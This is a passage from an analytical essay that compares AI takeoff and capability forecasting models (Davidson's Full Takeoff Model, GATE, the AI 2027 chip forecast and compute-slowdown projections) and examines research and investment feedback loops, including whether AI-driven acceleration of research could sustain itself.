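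The case is strong evidence against using physical training compute alone, but it is less clear whether it counts against effective compute. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency from the improvement that physical compute doesn't explain, so they can describe any new model as having enough effective compute for its score. Testing whether effective compute is sufficient requires estimating efficiency in advance or from other models.

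Post-training makes such advance estimates difficult. The Chinchilla equation covers only pre-training, and Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Epoch AI also says the data is limited, and suspects that reinforcement learning has become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3.

Adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together can also hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and raises reinforcement learning from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning compute grows a hundredfold, but total training compute only roughly doubles, which is worth 3 to 5 index points at the two slopes. If the model gains 15 points, researchers will attribute most of the improvement to algorithms. Another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would take 10²⁸ FLOP,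 about 50 times the developer's total training compute. A forecaster who extrapolated the apparent rate of algorithmic progress would therefore be projecting forward a burst of growth that the developer does not have the compute to repeat.

Something like this may already have happened. In Ho and colleagues' data, o1-mini, which OpenAI offered as a small, cheap reasoning model, scores 2.16 at its high setting, slightly above the far larger GPT-4.5.

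### Uneven progress across tasks

Using a single number also assumes that models with equal effective compute are equally good at everything. Ho and colleagues tested how well one capability score per model predicts results on individual benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the score explained 81% of the variation on average, which is a good fit for such a simple model. Models from the same developer tended to deviate from the predictions in similar ways. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and several did worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

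In *GATE*'s automation function, every system automates tasks in the same order. In practice, the order depends partly on what developers choose to train for, and it may also depend on how easily a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will advance fastest in software, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms could keep raising narrow capabilities while having less and less effect on broad ones, for example because data on ordinary work are scarce.

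The index would show such a split only to the extent that its benchmarks cover both kinds of task. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Dividing one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would count it twice, which could change the measured slope between compute and capability even if the models stayed the same.

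## Feedback from capability to investment and research

More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. It can also do some of the research that makes algorithms and chips more efficient. Through these investment and research feedback loops, gains in capability lead to further gains. Forecasts will miss any speed-up that AI itself causes if they omit the loops, and will predict too much acceleration if they exaggerate them.

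### AI as a researcher in the Full Takeoff Model

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model uses three formulas, called production functions, to calculate the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each output depends on capital, labour, effective compute and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Together, the outputs determine how much capital, computation and automation the next step of the simulation starts with.

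When AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does a share x of the tasks and keeps pace with the people doing the others, research output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Running many more AI systems raises it further, up to a limit set by the human tasks, which Davidson's best guess puts at 1/(1 − x)³:

| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
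|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

These gains are immediate, but they shrink as faster research uses up the easier ideas. They multiply any growth in human effort, so if funding doubles the input to research and AI doubles it again, total input rises fourfold. In Davidson's simulations, automation cuts the time to cross the FLOP gap by a factor of about 2.5.

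The model treats research as somewhat easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it may already do 40% of those in AI research. But some research tasks always need equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited human-level AI, without more equipment, would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the computation used for experiments counts as the equipment.

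The investment loop is cruder. Investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Human input to software research then grows 25% a year instead of 20%, and each year developers triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run, until that share reaches a cap. After that, AI affects investment mainly through economic growth. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training also grows four percentage points faster. Davidson mentions reinvested revenue and impressive demonstrations as possible reasons for the surge, but models neither in detail.

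### Investment without AI researchers in GATE

In *GATE*, a planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. In the basic version, the planner knows how much automation each investment will bring, so it can spend heavily on AI long before AI earns anything. Users can weaken this foresight by making the planner uncertain about how much computation is needed for automation. They can also lower research spending by making the planner overlook part of the benefit that research brings to society.

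Research progress in *GATE* depends only on spending, so AI systems don't appear as researchers. The paper defends this as a simplification that becomes more realistic as AI replaces human researchers, since money can buy either kind of labour. But the equations leave out that a dollar spent on AI labour should buy more research as AI improves. In the model, better AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer or research spending more worthwhile. Since the default returns to software research spending are also low, *GATE* probably understates the feedback loop between AI capability and research.

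### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. The condition for it follows from the same research equation as before, in which λ measures the benefit of more research and φ how much harder new ideas become to find. Research effort now includes work by AI. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%:

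1. Further ideas become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of A by φ%.
2. Better algorithms raise capability by c%, where c is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency.
3. More capable AI raises research effort by r × c%, where r is the elasticity of research effort to capability.
4. The additional effort raises the growth rate of A by λ × r × c%.

Progress accelerates if the gain from more research effort exceeds the loss from harder ideas, which means that λ × r × c must be greater than φ. Dividing both sides by φ gives the condition:

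*(λ/φ) × r × c > 1*

The strength of the research loop is the return to research multiplied by the response of research effort to capability and by the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If this product is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. The product must exceed 1 for each round of improvement to be larger than the last.

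Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. It can also hold for a while and then fail, because any of the elasticities can change.

### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They assume that capability responds to algorithms at a rate of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.72-fold increase in effective compute. With these values, research effort must rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point AI gains.

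The threshold can also be derived from one year of progress. With these inputs, algorithms triple in efficiency over the year, which adds about 7 points to the index, while research effort also triples. For AI to sustain that pace without more people or chips, those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

The paper estimates how much productivity actually responds to capability by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that using Claude made them roughly four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the research loop a strength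 of 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold for the loop to reach the threshold.

If human effort and experimental compute keep growing, successive rounds of a 0.56 loop could still eventually make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop. So AI can accelerate progress even if the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

The 9% estimate has weak support. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. They also take the fourfold figure from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the index score from another. More importantly, the figure covers only people's work, and research also requires experiments. If researchers account for 30% of research spending, as in the earlier example, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total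 research effort only 1.5-fold. That is less than 3% per point, which reduces the strength of the loop to 0.17.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last 5, the average would still be 9%, but the latest rate would be 14%, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the response is rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

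The threshold is uncertain too. The table keeps research effort tripling each year and changes the other two inputs, using the lower slope from Meta's models and the higher estimate of algorithmic progress:

| ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Algorithmic progress per year | Rise in research effort needed per point | Loop strength if the actual rise is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3× | 15% | 0.56 |
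| 15 | 10× | 7% | 1.18 |
| 9 | 3× | 26% | 0.34 |
| 9 | 10× | 12% | 0.71 |

Only the second row passes the threshold, and it is hard to reconcile with recent progress because it implies that growth in training compute contributed nothing.

The paper also suggests a way to estimate the response from spending. If better AI is worth the same as running more copies of weaker AI, the response of research effort to capability equals γ times inference's share of research spending. Evidence on trading training for inference implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If inference takes 10% of the budget, research effort rises by 1.5% to 3% per point of capability. Even with a γ of 0.3, inference would need about half of the research budget to meet the condition.

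Inference spending is already substantial. Gear Live (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents spent over $600 a day on tokens, and the top tenth spent over $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. But experiments are also expensive, so these figures don't show inference's share of total spending. The method could also understate the benefit of better models, since weaker models may be unable to do some research, however many are used.

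### What developers measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. The lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with people's, and Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

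More code doesn't produce proportionally more progress. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This bottleneck is the limit shown in Davidson's table, where tasks that AI can't do hold back the gains from the tasks it can do.

Anthropic has since introduced an index to measure the share of research that AI does, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated in more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

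Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate of how the rise to 26% could affect research output. If AI-led work took no human time, output would rise by a factor of 1.35 to 2.5. The capability frontier advances about 7.5 ECI points in six months, so the response would be 4% to 12% per point, below the threshold of 15%. The calculation overstates the gain from work that people still supervise but omits the gain from work that people and Claude do together.

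Anthropic compiled the index from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A more generous rater could raise the index without any change in the research.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Such a system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work.

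The exact figure is 3.1. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If every agent-day were worth a human day, research labour would be 4.1 times as large, almost the same as the fourfold gain at Anthropic, which wasn't enough to pass the threshold.

Outside checks are only beginning. METR examined the evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on automated AI research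 depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release and is too thin for forecasting.

### When agents run out of easy improvements

Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study that measures more directly what AI adds to algorithmic research. An agent tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. It found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more. This result comes from a single run on one small task, but it suggests that a company can't simply buy more research by running its current agents for longer.

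AI may also help with only part of the problem. Suppose that training involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computation falls to 55% of its original level, a gain of 1.8 times. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the gain could not exceed twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the remaining computation.

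A new model could start another spurt of progress by finding improvements that its predecessor missed. The NanoGPT result is therefore stronger evidence against an acceleration driven by more copies of today's agents than against one driven by better agents.

### Revenue and investors' expectations

The investment loop is already operating. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that the revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic is a notable exception. Over a similar period, frontier models have gained about 15 ECI points a year, roughly the gain that the paper's slope implies for a tenfold increase in training compute. If capability caused all of the revenue growth and companies spent a constant share of revenue on compute, a tenfold increase in compute would generate enough revenue to pay for only a threefold increase in compute. The strength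 of this loop is therefore log 3 / log 10, or 0.48.

When the condition includes the economy, the strengths of the loops add up. Revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which adds about 0.33 if these take 70% of the research budget. The total across all loops is about 1.4 if the research loop has a strength of 0.56, and 1.0 if its strength is 0.17. So the whole system could be at or above the threshold even though the research loop alone is well below it.

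These totals are probably too high. Some revenue growth comes from customers adopting capabilities that already existed, and the calculation assumes that chips don't get more expensive as companies buy more. Cunningham and colleagues do not calibrate this version, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

The loop is still negligible for the economy as a whole. The paper cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, 90% of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. Spread over 45 ECI points, this gives a loop strength of about 0.001. AI companies' revenue is therefore growing mainly because they are taking a larger share of existing spending. Because that share is small, it can keep rising for years, but once it stops, chip purchases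 can grow only as fast as the economy.

The companies can currently spend more than their revenue because outside investment finances most of their budgets, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Their spending therefore depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn. This makes the loop faster, because a company with a promising model can raise money for chips before the model has many customers. It also makes the loop less stable, because spending could fall while AI was still improving if investors lowered their expectations.

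Investors have been more willing to spend than Davidson expected. He guessed that worldwide spending on computation would double every three years, or grow about 26% a year, once investors recognized AI's potential. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has instead risen by about 70% a year. Dependence on investors would decline if AI revenue kept growing faster than capital spending. If revenue covered a tenth of capital spending and continued to triple each year while capital spending grew by 70%, it would cover all of it in about four years. Nobody has good estimates of how the cost of raising money responds to new capabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the missing data.

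Local opposition can also interrupt the loop between money and chips. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That total is small compared with AI capital spending of close to $1 trillion in 2026 alone.

### Why research may need the investment loop

If better algorithms bring most of their benefit in large training runs, the research loop can't continue for long on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing. If compute then grows tenfold, capability rises 20-fold to 200,000,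 because the developer can now use the better algorithms.

In this extreme case, better algorithms no longer raise capability, and the strength of the research loop falls to zero. The real effect is surely milder, but it works in the same direction. If the loop's strength is estimated from a period when compute was growing rapidly, the estimate will be too high for a period when compute is fixed.

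Scarce compute for experiments would weaken a different link, the response of research effort to capability. Suppose the research loop starts with a strength of 1.5, labour and experimental compute have equal weight, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If AI doubles the effective supply of labour while compute stays fixed, the strength falls to 1 and the acceleration ends. The strength falls to 0.27 if labour increases tenfold. With an elasticity above 1, the response would grow as AI labour became more abundant.

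More revenue could relieve both shortages by paying for chips, but factories and data centres take time to build. A rapid acceleration in software could therefore stall until more hardware is available.

Researchers might also adapt to a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past algorithms may favour large training runs because developers expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for alternatives. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could search for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. No one knows whether enough such methods exist, because the companies with the most researchers have never had to rely on them.

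## Forecasts made with the full chain, and how they have fared

Once modellers have chosen a value for every link, they can run the whole chain forward. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates when AI will be able to do all cognitive work, and *GATE* projects investment, automation and economic growth over time. As of October 2026, forecasters can compare several inputs and intermediate results with real data, but none of the final results.

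### Three years from 20% to 100%

The main output of the Full Takeoff Model is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson reached his median of about three years in steps:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple sum of growth rates, no automation | 8 |
| Fuller model of human investment, no automation | 12 |
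| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Random draws of the parameters, with a smaller typical FLOP gap | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The last two rows come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random. The FLOP gap shrinks to a median of 3.3 orders of magnitude because a low requirement for full automation rules out a large gap. The median time is 2.9 years, but a tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. Davidson then used his own judgment to widen this 80% interval to between 0.3 and 20 years, to allow for sudden breakthroughs and delays in deployment.

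The size of the gap affects the answer most, and more than proportionally. In the simple calculation, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross, but a gap of two orders takes only two or three years. Developers can cross a small gap largely by giving the biggest training run a greater share of the world's chips, which is quicker than making more chips. Crossing is also faster if human-level AI needs relatively little compute in total, because the gap is then small and developers still have plenty of room to raise that share when they start.

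The model also has a hidden assumption about early automation. Its code calculates the compute needed for every share of tasks from two numbers, the requirement for 100% and the FLOP gap. Suppose that someone decides the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the requirement for 20%:

| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess, in effective FLOP | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder |
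|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The compute required to automate 5% of tasks falls more than tenfold, even though those tasks have not become easier. Investors in the model start responding to AI's potential when it can automate 6% of tasks, so pessimistic assumptions about the hardest tasks bring the investment boom forward. A user who changes one parameter at a time can easily mistake this side effect for a finding about the world.

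The same problem affects one of the model's best-known lessons, that a slower takeoff means human-level AI arrives earlier if the total requirement stays the same. This holds in the model because a wider gap means useful automation starts sooner and speeds up research. In the real world, whatever makes takeoff slow might also weaken that speedup. If companies find AI hard to fit into their work, for example, it will probably contribute less to research too.

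### Davidson's inputs against the record

With the compute requirements from Cotra's report, the model's median date for human-level AI was 2043. Kannegieter, in a review that Davidson encouraged him to publish, gives five arguments for later dates. The growth rates measured since then mostly point the other way:

| Input | Davidson's assumption after investors wake up | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
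| Spending on computation | Doubles every 3 years | Grows about 70% a year at the largest cloud companies |
| FLOP per dollar | At first doubles every 3 years | Doubles every 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | Doubles about every 8 months, at 3× a year |
| Largest run's share of the world's chips | Grows 2× to 3× a year until it reaches a cap | Grows about 1.5× a year |

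The last row has a range because Davidson's figures are inconsistent. He describes the growth as threefold but gives a continuous rate of 72%, which is a doubling. The recent figure is the fivefold growth in training compute divided by the 3.3-fold growth in the stock of chips.

Algorithms account for the largest difference. Davidson knew that most measurements showed a doubling every one to two years, but followed Cotra in assuming slower progress for the algorithms that matter to human-level AI. He estimated that assuming faster progress would make the date two to five years earlier.

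At recent rates, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.7 at the start of Davidson's simple calculation. If efficiency tripled each year, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At that rate, the largest run would reach Davidson's requirement for 20% of tasks around the start of 2028 and the requirement for all tasks in 2031, even without any help from AI.

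That is twelve years before Davidson's median, but it depends on a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP that no one can verify and on rapid growth continuing for about five more years. Given the record, anyone who still accepts his requirement should forecast an earlier date than he did in 2023.

### GATE's investment boom

*GATE* projects much larger changes, and sooner. Its launch article reports investment in computing above 10% of world output, enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and economic growth of two to twenty times the usual 3% a year. The article warns against treating these results as precise predictions.

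Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, described the simulation results that had surprised them. Growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it had automated between 50% and 70%. With the default settings, the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, a result they call extremely unlikely.

Growth takes off early because the tasks that people still do hold the economy back less than one might think. Suppose AI takes over a share x of tasks, with unlimited AI labour available for them, and the people who did them move to other work. With *GATE*'s default setting for how far tasks depend on one another, ρ = −0.65, the economy's total labour input can rise by a factor of up to:

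*1 / (1 − x)^(1 + 1/0.65)*

At x = 30%, the limit is 2.5. If the change took five years, labour input would grow 20% a year. Output would rise more slowly unless the stock of machines and buildings grew as fast, but the boost would be very large by historical standards. If the displaced workers stopped working instead, the limit would be 1.7.

Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth forecasts with three changes. They let investors capture less of the benefit of research, had them assign a 50% chance to AI never being able to automate more than 30% of tasks, and assumed that displaced workers never found other jobs. With all three changes, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and passed 30% around full automation.

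### What the reviewers disputed

The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, called the model an impressive achievement and praised its separate treatment of better chips and better algorithms. His only real disagreement was with the idea that AI labour accumulates as "digital workers". In his view, algorithms, software and the machines that run them accumulate instead. He also considered the model's use of a constant ρ a significant limitation. AI that does routine work for an expert today may supervise or replace that expert later, so the relationship between human and AI labour could change during the period the model covers. If ρ were −2, the 2.5-fold limit above would fall to 1.7.

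In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, economists who host the podcast Justified Posteriors, also point out that *GATE* applies the same ρ to every pair of tasks. It treats trimming hedges and driving a bus as depending on each other as much as washing and cutting hair do. Benzell and Fradkin expect a minority of closely linked tasks to hold back the economy, so they advise users to choose a stricter value of ρ than the average pair of tasks would suggest.

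They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and studying the model hardly changed their minds. They argued that even if human-level AI had arrived the day they recorded the episode, there would not have been time to build the machines that physical work requires. Perhaps a quarter of work could be automated without new equipment, and AI would have had to take over all of it at once for growth to get that high.

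Benzell and Fradkin also tried lowering the model's FLOP gap from 55% to 40% of the distance between today's largest run and full automation. This delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and pushed full automation slightly later. Because the end point is fixed, a smaller gap means that automation starts later, which leaves the economy less extra output to invest. Davidson's model behaves the same way. *GATE*'s paper describes the gap as the main control on the speed of automation, but nobody has good evidence for its size.

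Even with the highest compute requirement the website allows, 10⁴¹ FLOP, they got growth of 10% a year by 2030. They concluded that users can't choose a future without a takeoff, which makes the model a poor tool for comparing scenarios. If every allowed input leads to a takeoff, the model's results can't show that one is likely.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. AI in *GATE* never improves factories, medicines or anything else outside computing. Potlogea and Ho add that the model can't produce a rapid acceleration from software alone unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. Because the model is criticized from both sides, they favor moderate confidence and find it hard to justify near-certainty that explosive growth will or won't happen. Their conclusion is sensible, but it would be stronger if *GATE*'s inputs also allowed for an ordinary future.

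### An optimum is not a forecast

*GATE* differs most obviously from reality on investment. It put the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. Actual AI capital spending is only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

The figure is what a planner with perfect foresight would choose, so it shouldn't be scored as a failed forecast. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even one year would be worth a huge sum to the planner. Real investors don't know whether automation will come, can't keep all the benefits, and compete with one another. Golub notes that a planner's solution would match a market's if markets were sufficiently complete and research had no side effects on others, but neither condition holds for AI.

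The gap could mean that the world invests too little, or that the model is wrong. Potlogea and Ho lean towards the first explanation, but say they can't identify the main cause. When they assumed that investors capture less of the benefit from research, the figure for 2025 barely changed. Adding uncertainty lowered it only to about 15% of world output.

*GATE*'s adjustment costs probably explain much of the gap in dollars. Suppose the starting stock of chips is worth $200 billion, roughly its value at the beginning of 2025. With the default formula, spending $25 trillion a year on chips adds 2.3 times the stock each year, or about $460 billion worth at ordinary prices. The other 98% of the money covers the extra cost of expanding so quickly. If half of the $25 trillion went to research instead, the planner would still add 1.9 times the stock each year.

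The real stock tripled in 2025. Using *GATE*'s figure for depreciation, that required additions at a rate of about 1.4 times the stock a year. The planner therefore added chips less than twice as fast as the real industry, although it spent dozens of times as much. The huge investment figure is weak evidence that the world should spend trillions more, because the figure depends on a cost formula that recent experience contradicts.

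*GATE* can also be used with real compute instead of the planner's. On current trends, and with the maximum inference the model allows, the largest training run would reach the start of *GATE*'s automation range around the end of 2026 and the level for automating 30% of tasks about a year later. But at maximum inference, each digital worker needs 100,000 times the usual computation, so the world's chips could run very few of them, and this early capability would not produce 20% growth.

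### The AI 2027 chip forecast

Dean's forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, does make predictions that can be scored. Dean describes his projections of chip production and ownership as fairly independent of the scenario's rapid AI progress, so they test the first link of the chain and little else. The later estimates rest on data from Epoch AI, and the unit is again the H100-equivalent:

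| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1× | 3× |
| Growth in annual additions, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2× | 2.7× |
| Growth of the leading company's compute | 3.4× a year | About 4× a year, at OpenAI |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | Nearly 50 million, if the trend holds |

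The forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled. Dean started from a stock that was about a quarter too large, then underestimated its growth. If the stock keeps growing faster than Dean assumed, his forecasts for 2026 and 2027 will be too low by a wider margin.

The result also depends on whether chips count when they are sold or when they start running. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that global capacity exceeded 15 million chips, but that figure seems to leave out most sales from the last quarter of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million chips were running at the end of 2025, so Dean's number was slightly too high if he meant installed chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI data page, gives a global capacity of 20.2 million on 31 March 2026, which fits a delay of about three months between sale and use.

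Dean's power forecast was also reasonable. He projected 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025. The first 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, so at the same rate 20 million would need at least 13.

Dean's spending forecast was less accurate. He expected data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Spending has run about a year ahead of that schedule, while the stock of chips is perhaps a fifth larger than he expected. Some of the money pays for buildings and power that chips will use later. But a forecaster who knew only the actual spending and used Dean's prices would have overestimated the number of chips.

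### How a compute slowdown would spread

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, reduces the chain to two equations and asks what happens when compute grows more slowly. The first makes METR's time horizon, Y, a function of effective training compute:

*Y = F(A × C)*

A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. The second is the familiar research equation, with experimental compute, E, as the only input:

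*growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × E^λ*

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/φ times the growth rate of E. Write ε for the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute. Then:

*growth rate of Y = ε × (growth rate of C + λ/φ × growth rate of E)*

The next step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, so the equation simplifies to:

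*growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/φ) × growth rate of research compute*

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a roughly constant rate. This implies that ε was constant, which means that F is a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

The slowdown counts twice because it affects training runs and also the experiments that improve algorithms. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms threefold, which implies λ/φ of 0.79. Compute growth then falls to twofold. The last column uses the paper's estimate of 0.454 for ε:

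| Stage | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 7.4 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms haven't yet | 2× | 3× | 6× | 10.2 months |
| Algorithms have slowed too | 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 14.7 months |

A forecaster who adjusted only for compute would expect progress to slow by 28%, but the full slowdown is 50%. This would double the time needed to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude, from 3.7 years to 7.4.

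λ determines how soon the second effect arrives. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore the transition because they expect half of any adjustment to take only months when compute grows quickly. In this example, half of the slowdown in algorithms arrives after seven months if λ is 1, about a year and a half if it is 0.4 (the value from chess), and more than four years if it is 0.14 (*GATE*'s value). A short pause in chip purchases might therefore do little harm to algorithms, but a decade of slower growth would do a lot.

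### The delays

To model a realistic slowdown, the researchers used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by the technology news site The Information. They assumed chips would keep improving at their past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at nearly its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

In this scenario, AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves in two years' time, a milestone two years away isn't delayed, one four years away takes six years, and one six years away takes ten.

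Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They mostly estimated the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. At that slope, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

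The largest models still fell a little short of the line. If that bend is real, each further gain needs more compute than the last, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Two model families are too few to establish whether the bend is real, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much the delays depend on the shape of F.

### Was history one steady path?

If two quantities each grow at a constant rate, the ratio of their growth rates is constant, whatever connects them. If algorithms had improved threefold every year regardless of compute, the record from 2019 to 2025 would look the same, but a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress much less. The proportional rule therefore comes from the research equation. The steady trends can't confirm it because they include no large slowdown in compute that could distinguish the two explanations.

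Recent history also looks less steady. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, yet Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability advanced roughly twice as fast after spring 2024 as before. Epoch AI's data show that new computing capacity worldwide grew more slowly after 2023. If capability simply followed compute, its progress should have slowed or held its pace. Reasoning models and better data could plausibly explain the speedup, but neither has a separate term in the two equations.

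The assumption of a constant split between training and experiments is also doubtful. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker note that the split wouldn't matter if each use's share of compute matched its contribution to effective compute, and they find this plausible. But elsewhere they put training at a tenth of research compute, and with λ/φ at 0.95 it would need to be about half for the shares to match. If training compute stayed flat while experiment compute grew fourfold a year, the simplified equation would predict almost twice as much growth in the time horizon as the full one.

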